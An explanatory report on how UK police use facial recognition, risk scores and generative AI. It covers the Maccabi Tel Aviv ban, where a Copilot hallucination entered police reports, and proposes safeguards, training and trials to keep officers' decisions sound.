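In Bridges, the 2020 case against South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal found that the force's rules on live facial recognition left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court accepted objective categories, such as people suspected of an offence, but one category covered "other persons where intelligence is required", which could have meant almost anyone. The ruling on discretion therefore concerned decisions officers make before an alert, not their decision to stop someone after it.

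The court also found a breach of the equality duty, even though officers checked the matches. The duty required the force to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than others. An officer who compares one pair of faces at a time cannot discover that, however careful she is, and may have biases of her own. The College of Policing now tells forces that the duty covers the deciding officer's role as well as the software and cameras.

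Mr Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's revised policy, arguing that it still let officers use live facial recognition almost anywhere in London. On 21 April 2026, the judges, Holgate and Farbey, rejected the claim because the policy set clear enough limits on why, where and against whom the Met could use it. The policy allows the Met to draw on "operational experience" to identify crime hotspots, which the judges took to mean the force's collective, evidence-based experience rather than one officer's hunch.

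The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty, so the court did not decide either question. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, considers the questions this narrow challenge left open. The judgment also contains little about how officers behave after an alert. Ms Carlo had watched many deployments, but the court excluded or gave no weight to substantial parts of her evidence, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). The Met's rule against relying on an alert alone is a good one, but the case did not test whether officers follow it.

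### The proposed law

The government plans to give police use of facial recognition a statutory basis through the Police Reform Bill. Its consultation closed in February 2026 after receiving 13,845 submissions. In its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office promises specific powers and obligations for users and a new independent oversight body. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry*, police would need grounds to believe that wanted people may be in an area before using live facial recognition there, and forces would need independent tests for bias. If a force broke the rules, the oversight body could take action that might lead to a court injunction.

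Most of these measures would apply before an officer sees a match. They might reduce false matches but would not ensure that an officer looked for other evidence. According to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*, 12 digital rights groups went further on retrospective searches in a joint statement, saying police should search only images that are up to date and lawfully obtained. This rule might have kept Mr Choudhury's 2021 photograph out of the search.

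Rules on what officers should do after a match could go into the new statutory code of practice. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November but asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code (Biometric Update, *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*). The government had not yet put the Bill before Parliament. Until it becomes law, officers have to work with existing law, the College of Policing's guidance and their force's policy.

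## What changes when the machine supplies text instead of a score?

A language model is software that writes text, such as a summary of a case file, an answer to a question or a first draft of a report. The text can include false statements, such as "he has two convictions for assault", that read like true ones.

### How a language model produces a false fact

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large amount of writing, then train it further to give helpful answers.

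Suppose a user asks when a foreign football club last played in Britain, and the model has written "The club's last match in the UK was against". Several British clubs could plausibly come next. Once the model picks one, a competition and date that fit it become more likely, and the finished sentence will be specific and grammatical. None of these steps involves looking up the match. The model produces true and false sentences in the same way, so the false ones are just as fluent. Training can make "I do not know" a more likely answer, but users cannot depend on getting it.

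Many systems reduce the problem by giving the model source text to work from. To answer a search query, the system finds web pages or documents and adds their text to the user's question. For a summary or a draft report, the user supplies the file, notes or transcript. The model is then more likely to follow the source, but it can still merge two events, reverse who did what to whom, or fill a gap with a guess.

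Users can easily lose track of whether a tool has retrieved text or written it. Police1's *Generative AI 101 for police leaders* explains that Microsoft's Copilot retrieves existing emails when a user asks it to find them, but writes new text when the user asks for a summary. An officer can trust that a retrieved email exists, but she cannot assume that an event happened if she has read about it only in a summary.

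### Where generated text enters the National Decision Model

A score usually enters the NDM at the assessment stage, as one estimate of how likely harm is. Generated text can enter a stage earlier, as information. Suppose a machine-written summary of the police logs wrongly states that Lee has never used a weapon, and PC Malik reads it on her way to Dana's flat. She would take this as fact and base her assessment on it, so even careful reasoning could lead her to a badly wrong conclusion.

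Advice to use professional judgement helps less with text than with a score. An officer can decide how much weight to give a "high" rating, but she has no reason to question a sentence that looks like an ordinary entry from the file. If she copies it into her notes, the next reader may think she established the claim herself, though nobody will have graded it the way police grade intelligence from an informant.

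### The Maccabi Tel Aviv match

On 16 October 2025 Birmingham's safety advisory group, convened by the city council, decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get no tickets for a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended this. The force had real reasons for concern, including intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves". But it had planned to let the supporters attend until it looked into the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

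The force put its case in writing twice. On 10 October its gold commander, the officer in charge of strategy, wrote to the group's chair, who had asked for a clearer rationale. On 24 October, after the government had criticised the decision, the force gave the group a longer report for what the chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". Sir Andy Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the evidence in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* and listed eight inaccuracies in the longer report.

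| What the force reported | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 when discussing a match in Paris |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force merged several sources and wrongly stated the result as fact |
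| Between 500 and 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | The Dutch police knew of one flag, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentioned an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group |
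| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

A member of the force told Cooke's inspectors that the West Ham match came from a Copilot search and was "an AI hallucination", the usual term for plausible but false output. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee concluded from confidential evidence, in its inquiry report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), that a Copilot query had also produced some of the claims about Amsterdam, including some in the letter of 10 October. The committee does not specify which claims.

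The West Ham match cannot have caused the group's decision, because it first appeared in the report of 24 October, eight days later. The AI-generated claims in the earlier letter could have contributed. Officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but Cooke thought the commanders would have had the errors in mind when they made their recommendation.

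The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious allegations against the police, is examining who used the tool. It alleges that a staff member researching intelligence for the match took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The committee saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that senior officers did not know about it at first.

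Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, twice gave MPs a wrong explanation for the West Ham match. On 1 December he attributed it to "social media scraping", and on 6 January he said it came from a Google search and that his force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter of 12 January. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, quotes him as writing that the error "arose as result of a use of Microsoft Co Pilot" and that he had believed otherwise until the previous Friday. The committee accepted that he had not deliberately misled it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since others in the force knew about Copilot by 6 January.

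### What people got wrong

The silver commander, who was in charge of tactics, wrote the report, and the force's most senior level approved it. Copilot did not decide what went into it. According to Cooke, some of the material never passed through the force's intelligence structure, and the intelligence commander took no part in preparing the report. Anyone involved could have checked the West Ham match against a list of fixtures in a few minutes.

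At least one of the other errors seems to have been human. Somebody probably attached a real figure, 5,000 officers, to the wrong city, and Guildford later called it a "professional assumption". The mistake resembles a hallucination, so a reader could not have told from the wording whether a person or a machine had made it. Wherever the claim about the river came from, the force already had official Dutch reports that gave the correct account.

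Both Cooke and the Home Affairs Committee found confirmation bias in how the force assessed the Maccabi supporters. That may explain why nobody questioned the false claims, which all made the supporters look more dangerous or harder to police. Dutch officers in the predictive policing experiment similarly trusted advice that matched their intuition. A language model could worsen this bias, because a user who asks only for examples of disorder will probably get a one-sided answer.

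Several failures had no apparent connection with AI:

- The officer who spoke to the Dutch police on 1 October threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. Nobody had recorded the meeting, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had told him.
- The force spoke only to the Dutch police, although Maccabi had played more recently in other countries.
- It did not consult Birmingham's Jewish community until after it had recommended excluding the supporters.
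- The advisory group did not challenge the police evidence firmly enough, according to the committee, even though the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record.

Removing Copilot would have prevented the fictitious match and some of the false claims about Amsterdam, but the notes and consultation would still have been missing, and the force might well have made the same recommendation.

On 14 January the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament she had no confidence in Guildford, though she could not dismiss him, according to West Midlands News. He retired two days later. In August the IOPC announced it was investigating him, another senior officer and the staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two more senior officers for possible misconduct. The IOPC has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

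The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). In its final report that September, the inspectorate wanted the College of Policing to cover AI in its intelligence guidance, and chief constables to apply robust quality checks to any intelligence product written with the help of AI. It did not recommend a general ban.

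### How police used generative AI in 2026

Derbyshire Constabulary authorised Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers entered no operational, sensitive or personal data.

The government expects much more from the technology. The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* announces pilots in up to ten forces during 2026–27, in which AI will help officers sort and summarise digital evidence and disclose it to the defence. The government plans to extend the tools to every force in 2027 and predicts that they will free up millions of hours a year. It reports that AI reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours in a kidnapping case, which led to an early guilty plea. These are the government's own claims, and it gives no error rate for any of the tools. It announced the national roll-out before the pilots had produced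 any results.

Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, told some forces to stop using AI to turn interview transcripts into statements for court because its accuracy was uncertain, according to *Brytyjski wymiar sprawiedliwości zmaga się z nowym problemem. Chodzi o AI*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita about Financial Times reporting. He suggested there were similar doubts about AI-written lists of material for disclosure, but he knew of no case that had collapsed because of AI.

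Derbyshire is now the subject of two inquiries, neither of which has reached a finding. In June 2026, Henrys's *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’* reported that prosecutors were contacting defence teams and courts whose cases the officer's conduct might have affected. The second inquiry concerns a detective who, according to the IOPC (2026), allegedly used AI to create policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions. HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία* relays a Financial Times report that this case involves decision logs, in which investigators record the reasons for each step.

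If the second allegation is true, generated text entered the NDM at its last stage as well as its first. A decision log is useful because it shows what the officer was thinking. When a model supplies the reasons, a supervisor or court cannot tell whether they guided the decision or only sound good. This is much less of a problem when an officer writes her own reasons and uses approved software to correct the grammar, provided she checks that the meaning has not changed.

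### Four checks on generated text

An officer should treat a claim in a search answer as a lead until she has found it in a document that somebody responsible produced. If the tool gives a link, she should open it and find the relevant passage, because the page may not support the claim. Asking the same model whether it is sure is not an independent check. She should look closely at names, dates, numbers and who did what, since the report on Amsterdam misidentified who went into the water.

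Generated text should carry a label that stays with each sentence when somebody copies it into another document, because a note on the cover is easily lost. A sentence labelled "Copilot search, not checked" might have prompted the silver commander to look up the West Ham match, and would have made it harder for the force to give MPs the wrong explanation. Once an officer has confirmed the claim, she can replace the label with a citation to the original document.

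*A summary can omit facts as well as invent them.* Checking each sentence against the file will reveal inventions but not omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to check. To find omissions, the officer has to start from the file. Before reading a summary of Lee's record, PC Malik could list the facts that would change her decision, such as weapons, strangulation, threats to kill or a recent separation, and then search the original logs for them. A search for "strangulation" will miss a log that says "hands round her neck", so in a serious case she should read the most important entries in full.

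*Officers should keep the prompt and the output when the decision is serious.* The prompt shows whether the user asked a fair question, and the output shows what the tool supplied before anyone edited it. Running the same prompt later may not reproduce the answer, because many systems generate text partly at random and suppliers update their models. Without a record, nobody may be able to reconstruct what an officer relied on, as with the lost notes of the Dutch meeting. Keeping the prompt does not excuse entering data the force has prohibited.

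### What the checks cost

Suppose a model reduces a 60-page file to 20 statements and saves PC Malik 40 minutes of reading. If each statement has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent, about one summary in three will contain at least one error. Checking all 20 statements at a minute each would use up half the time saved.

She could instead check only the five statements that matter to her decision and spend ten minutes searching the file for omissions, for a net saving of 25 minutes. She should mark the other 15 as unchecked, because a colleague may later rely on one of them for a different purpose. These figures are invented, but a force could measure the real ones during a pilot. The useful figure is the time saved after checking, which may be much lower than the time saved in writing.

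A model may save no time on some tasks. If it drafts a statement from an hour-long interview, checking the draft against the whole recording could take an officer longer than writing the statement herself. The witness can also correct the draft, but he may accept a confidently worded phrase that he never used. Luck's *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately* cites advice from the courts service that a person must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output, a standard that a quick skim would not meet.

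Large collections of evidence are harder still to check. In the kidnapping case, officers could watch the clips the software picked out, but to find everything it missed they would have had to watch the rest of the 800 hours. A random sample of eight hours would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including any particular moment. Officers therefore depend on the force having already tested the tool on footage whose contents are known.

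Officers also need enough experience to notice when something is missing. LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'* describes a report by London Assembly member Marina Ahmad, who wants newer officers to keep doing some evidence work by hand. She argues that they may otherwise never learn to spot a tool's mistakes. This would reduce the promised savings, but a force that relies on officers to catch errors has to train them to do it.

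The IOPC warned police chiefs in October 2026 that unclear policies could lead officers into misconduct without their realising it. Requiring officers to check everything without giving them time to do so could have a similar effect, because busy officers would sign for checks they had not made. Forces can reasonably ask for less checking when an officer uses Copilot to tidy up meeting minutes. When the text will help decide whether someone loses their liberty or gets protection, the officer needs time to check it properly. If the file is only ten pages long, she may do better to read the file herself.

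## How could the model and the procedures around it be adapted?

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on officers reasoning carefully about algorithmic outputs. The National Decision Model is meant to support that reasoning, so anyone who wants to add algorithms to it should first ask whether the model does so.

### Is the National Decision Model sound?

UK forces have taught the NDM for more than a decade, but Boulton argues that nobody has shown it leads to better decisions. She finds this awkward for the College of Policing, which wants police practice to follow research evidence, and asks whether someone could use the lack of evidence to challenge a decision in court. Such a challenge seems unlikely to succeed on that basis alone, because a judge would ask whether the officer had lawful grounds, not whether researchers had validated the NDM.

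Boulton also doubts that the model matches how people decide under pressure. The NDM encourages slow, deliberate analysis. Research on expertise suggests that experienced people often recognise a situation as similar to earlier ones and quickly see a workable response, while novices depend more on following steps. The model may therefore help a new constable more than a veteran.

Studies of officers partly support her. None of the 26 detectives in a simulated investigation into a child's sudden death mentioned the NDM as an influence on their decisions. In a 2016 study, Boulton and a colleague asked firearms officers about past armed confrontations, and none of them mentioned it either. But officers may follow the stages without naming them. In a 2011 study by Edwards, which Boulton reviews, officers had no time to think about the model when they used force, yet recognised its elements in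 hindsight. They described using it consciously only in unfamiliar situations. Recognising the elements afterwards is weak evidence that officers followed the model, since almost any sensible decision includes some information, some options and an action.

Police leaders disagreed about the model in a 2022 study of decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some valued it as a prompt to consider several sides of a decision, while others used it more often after deciding, to make the decision defensible. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues warned that officers could end up choosing whatever is easiest to defend, or could keep relying on intuition but become less open about it. A risk score could make that intuition easier to hide, because an officer who acted on a hunch could give the score as her reason.

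On this evidence, new questions in the NDM would do little for an officer with seconds to act. They are more likely to help with a domestic abuse grade, a custody decision or a retrospective facial match, where she has minutes or hours. Edwards also found people using the NDM deliberately in unfamiliar situations, and machine outputs are still unfamiliar to many officers.

### The joint decision model as a precedent

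The College of Policing has adapted the NDM before. It says the joint decision model for major incidents differs from the NDM only in its central box, which contains "Working together, saving lives, reducing harm" instead of the Code of Ethics. Police commanders must still follow the Code.

The College also accepts that when the services disagree, their commanders may jointly reach a decision that the police would not have made alone. Police commanders can agree to it as long as it is proportionate, lawful, necessary and ethical.

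The College can therefore add a new source of advice to the model without rebuilding it. For algorithms, it should not do this by changing the centre again. The three emergency services needed a shared purpose, which the central box could supply. An officer with a risk score already has a purpose and a code, but lacks information about the score. A fire commander who disagrees with her can also explain why, whereas a risk tool's output often cannot be explained.

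### ALGO-CARE: eight principles for a force

ALGO-CARE is one of two existing frameworks that could supply some of that information. Marion Oswald, Jamie Grace, Sheena Urwin and Geoffrey Barnes developed it, with Durham's HART as their case study. *ALGOCARE* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) presents it as a way to turn public law and human rights principles into practical guidance for forces that deploy assessment tools.

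The name stands for eight principles. The table gives a plain reading of each and suggests what an officer might gain if her force applied it well.

| Principle | What the project team has to settle | What the officer could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The tool advises and a person decides | Freedom to depart from the output |
| Lawful | The force has a legal basis for the tool and its data | A clear list of the decisions the tool may inform |
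| Granular | The tool separates cases finely enough for its purpose | A warning if one "high" band covers very different people |
| Ownership | Somebody is clearly in control of the tool and its data | A named person to tell about a fault |
| Challengeable | People can dispute a result | A way to get a wrong output corrected |
| Accurate | The tool performs well enough for its purpose | The error rate |
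| Responsible | The force uses the tool fairly and answers for it | A note of any group for which the tool works badly |
| Explainable | The team can give reasons for an output | The main records behind a score |

Sheffield Hallam University, where Grace works, gives an example of how the framework affects design. Data scientists have to be clear whether they are building a highly accurate tool or a highly sensitive one, which is likely to flag many innocent people. Oswald and colleagues also want forces' contracts to require suppliers to disclose how their software works, so that someone can investigate it later. An officer cannot obtain that information if her force did not ask for it when it bought the tool.

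The National Police Chiefs' Council's data analytics lead and Business Change Council endorsed ALGO-CARE, and a review in September 2021 found it still current. Sheffield Hallam University describes it as the national standard for the UK. However, Statewatch's *England and Wales*, a campaign group's article from August 2026, reports that the biometrics commissioner, William Webster, found "no evidence" of forces following a national decision-making model when they bought technology. It is unclear which model he meant, but his remark is a reason not to assume that forces follow a published standard.

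### RUDI: a guide to building a tool

RUDI deals with the practical work of building a machine-learning tool. Sayer, Polajnar and Spence (2025), in *RUDI*, see it as a complement to ALGO-CARE and divide the work into four stages:

- Rationale: a team of police staff and data scientists agrees what problem it wants to solve, defines terms such as "high harm" and writes a business case.
- Unification: the team merges records from different databases and checks their quality.
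- Development: data scientists build and test several models, look for bias and choose one.
- Implementation: the force tests how the model fits into daily work, then maintains it.

The team can return to earlier stages as it learns more. For instance, if it finds during development that half the records lack an outcome, it may have to go back to unification or drop the project.

The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Advisor funded the research. Sayer and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and interviewed staff at a large English force that had built a pilot algorithm for ranking suspects. They then worked with a smaller force that wanted to rank suspects who cause serious harm. Its staff met the researchers eight times between April and July 2024 and used RUDI to develop a business case.

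That test covered only the planning part. It did not show that RUDI leads to a better tool, let alone better decisions by officers, and Sayer and colleagues do not report that either force finished a tool using it. RUDI is free to download, with templates and a chatbot, but its availability does not show how many forces use it. The article, published in August 2025, described a lack of national guidance, although the College had published a guide for project leads two months earlier.

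RUDI's most useful product for an officer would be the "model card", which records how a model works, how developers tested it and where it is weak. Data scientists write the card mainly for other specialists and auditors, but a force could cut it to one page for officers, covering what the tool predicts, how often it is wrong and which data it lacks. Officers can also contribute at the rationale stage. Before anyone spends money on a tool, a custody sergeant on the team could point out that its score will arrive after she has to decide.

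### Train officers on the tool's mistakes

Forces could leave the NDM unchanged and train officers better. Officers already know the NDM but not how a particular tool fails, so all the training time could go on that tool's failures. The IOPC wants training to go beyond raising awareness and cover how to apply AI in practice.

Sayer and colleagues cite aviation research from 2000 which found that telling users about a system's limits and warning them to verify its results did not reduce automation bias enough. Letting users experience the system's failures during training can help. An officer might grade 20 old cases with a tool's advice, some of it wrong, and then find out which advice she should have rejected. The trainers would need to explain how often the tool fails in real use, because an officer who saw it fail five times in an afternoon might stop trusting it altogether.

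Forces could add "consider the opposite", a technique that Fahsing and colleagues tested in 2023 by training investigators to actively look for alternative explanations. Boulton reports that these investigators produced more thorough and varied hypotheses. An officer shown a "medium" rating could briefly list reasons why it might be too low. The study concerned criminal investigations, so it is only indirect evidence about risk scores.

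The main drawback is the time required. Half a day for 2,000 officers is about 8,000 hours, and a force would have to repeat some of it whenever the tool changed significantly.

### Add a question to the model

The College could instead add standard questions about machine outputs to the NDM. This single change would reach every force in England and Wales, and supervisors could use the same questions when reviewing decisions.

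The model's text already suggests 20 questions for the first three stages alone, and few officers will remember more. Boulton also cites a warning by Power and Alison that officers may keep going round the model when they should act. Extra questions about algorithms at every stage could add to that delay, and most police decisions don't involve an algorithm.

Adding one question at the information stage would avoid most of this: "Did a machine produce any of this information, and what could it not have taken into account?" Officers who answered yes could turn to a separate page with more detailed questions for each stage. This would cost very little, but the studies of detectives and firearms officers give no reason to expect it to have a large effect on its own. It might improve officers' notes more than their decisions.

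### Write a procedure for each tool

A written procedure for each tool can set out how far an officer should trust a particular output, which a general question cannot do. It can be as specific as the Met's rule that officers should not generally arrest someone on a facial recognition alert alone.

A procedure for the domestic abuse flag in PC Malik's case might fit on one page. It would state what event the tool predicts, what share of its flags prove wrong and how old its data is. It would allow officers to use the flag when they set a risk grade or decide whom to visit first, but forbid them to use it as the only ground for an arrest or a forced entry. It would also include a contact for officers to call if they disagreed with the flag and could safely wait.

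The main objection to tool-specific procedures is the amount of work. According to Statewatch, the research project PROBabLE Futures found that police and other criminal justice agencies in England and Wales were actively using at least 27 AI tools and trialling another 27. If 43 forces each wrote their own procedure for every tool they used, many of the procedures would be poor or out of date. A rigid procedure could also fetter officers' discretion, so each would need an exception for unusual facts.

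Officers who follow a separate procedure for each tool may also miss problems that arise between tools. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reports that the PROBabLE Futures team wants research into the "chaining" of AI systems, in which one system's output can become another's input. If a language model summarised Dana's file and a risk tool then used the summary, an officer could follow both procedures and still miss an error that passed from one to the other.

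Even so, forces should probably start here, because trainers and screen designers need the same facts about the tool. A force that cannot fill one page with those facts is not ready to give officers the tool's output.

### Let officers judge before they see the score

Training and procedures both rely on officers remembering them, but a screen can be designed to take officers through the steps in the right order. For a second assessment of Dana's case, a specialist would first enter her own grade and main reason. The system would then show her that 40 of 135 similar cases ended in serious harm, with a likely range of 22 to 38 per cent. It would also list the main records behind the flag and the date of the latest data. She could then keep or change her grade, and the system would save both versions.

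The evidence is stronger for some parts of this design than for others. Experiments that Green cites support asking people for their own view first, and Durham's custody officers showed this is practical by recording their own forecasts. The case for showing reasons is weaker, because explanations did not reduce selective acceptance among the Dutch officers. Reasons might still help an officer notice that she and the tool have counted the same arrest. A range conveys uncertainty better than a single figure, but people may read it as "about 30 per cent".

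Asking officers for their own view before showing them the score could also backfire. An officer who has just typed "medium" may stick to that grade despite a sound warning, and a busy officer may enter anything to get to the score. The system must never delay an urgent alert while it waits for an answer. The force would have to pay for the change, and a supplier might charge heavily if the contract did not cover it.

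### A trial to compare the changes

A force could first test all four changes in a simulation. Boulton proposes using simulated decisions to compare people with and without NDM training on timing, errors, outcomes and confidence. The same method would suit algorithmic outputs, because researchers can write the cases and decide when the tool is wrong.

Agreement with the tool should not be the measure of success. If the tool is wrong in five of 20 cases, an officer who agrees with it every time will get those five wrong.

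| | Cases in which the officer followed the tool | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 20 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 15 |
| Officer B | 14 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 15 | 17 |
| Officer C | 14 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 15 | 11 |

Officers B and C agree with the tool equally often, but B improves on it and C does much worse. A good change to the model or its procedures would help more officers improve on the tool as B does. Researchers could also give different officers the same file with only the suspect's ethnicity or sex changed. If officers lowered the "high" rating more often for a white suspect than for a black one, nothing else in the file could explain the difference.

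Officers in a simulation know that nobody will get hurt, so the forces would then need a field trial. Officers on the same team share advice, so it would be better to allocate whole teams than individuals. Suppose several forces have 80 teams between them. Each team could work with or without each of four changes, which are the training, the new NDM question, the tool procedure and the new screen. That makes 16 combinations, with five teams in each. For each change, 40 teams would have it and 40 would not, so one trial could test all four. This works best if the effect of each change does not depend much on the others. If training only helped teams that also had the procedure, five teams per combination might be too few to show it.

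The trial should measure what happened to people as well as what officers decided. For domestic abuse, that means serious injuries, repeat violence and whether victims felt safer. Some of this information should come from hospitals and victims, because police records alone could mislead. Chicago police had a list meant to identify people for help that might prevent gun violence. Sayer and colleagues cite a study that found people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because it led to more enforcement.

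Forces should also compare how often officers departed from the same output for different groups, and in which direction. If officers lowered a "high" rating for 20 per cent of white suspects and 10 per cent of black suspects, someone should read the files to find out why. The white suspects might have had more facts in their favour, or officers might have believed them more readily.

Forces cannot tell from outcomes whether each flag was right, because police action may have prevented the predicted harm. They could not ethically leave high-risk victims unprotected to find out.

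Random allocation partly solves this problem, because researchers can compare the total harm in each half of the trial without knowing which individual predictions were right. But if a new screen cut serious harm from 5 to 4 per cent of cases, each half would need about 6,700 cases, by a standard calculation, to have a good chance of detecting the reduction. Allocating whole teams would raise that number. The trial would show whether the change helped, but the tool's error rate would remain uncertain wherever officers had acted on its output.

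### Who could make the changes

The College of Policing controls the text of the NDM and could add the new question itself. In 2025, according to Boulton, the College was developing an APP on decision making, and the longer list would fit well there. Chief officers decide how their forces use AI, so they can write procedures and improve training without waiting for the College. Police Scotland and the Police Service of Northern Ireland would have to make their own decisions.

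PoliceAI, the national centre that launched in June 2026, could do much of the shared work for England and Wales. The NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026) reports that it has about 50 staff and £75 million over three years. According to the government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, its AI Lab will test models and may build user interfaces for them, and PoliceAI can help forces pay for training. It could therefore supply a standard one-page procedure and a screen that has officers make their own judgement before they see the algorithm's output. Its director answers to the head of the College of Policing, which should make it easier to keep the guidance on AI and the NDM consistent. The government plans to move the centre into a new National Police Service, which might weaken that link.

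The centre's public register could also help officers, because it will set out what each tool does, its risks and how forces reduce them. The Home Office promised a first version by autumn 2026. Statewatch expects gaps because the register may leave out information exempt from freedom of information law, and completing it does not appear to be compulsory. The government says it will act if chief constables do not complete it.

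The Lab's published tasks concentrate on the models and how usable they are, which is different from testing the officers who use them. Northumbria University reports that PROBabLE Futures has recommended independent national evaluation of AI tools beyond facial recognition. Such an evaluation could include officers' decisions.

PoliceAI's first projects mostly involve case files, digital evidence and images, so a trial of risk scores may have to wait. But its pilots of evidence tools in up to ten forces offer an early chance to compare procedures and screens. The centre could choose at random which teams get a tool first and compare them with the teams still waiting. Andy Marsh, the head of the College, wants rigorous evaluation before successful tools spread "like wildfire". The comparison would have to happen soon, because the government plans to extend the evidence tools to every force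 in 2027, which would leave no teams without them.
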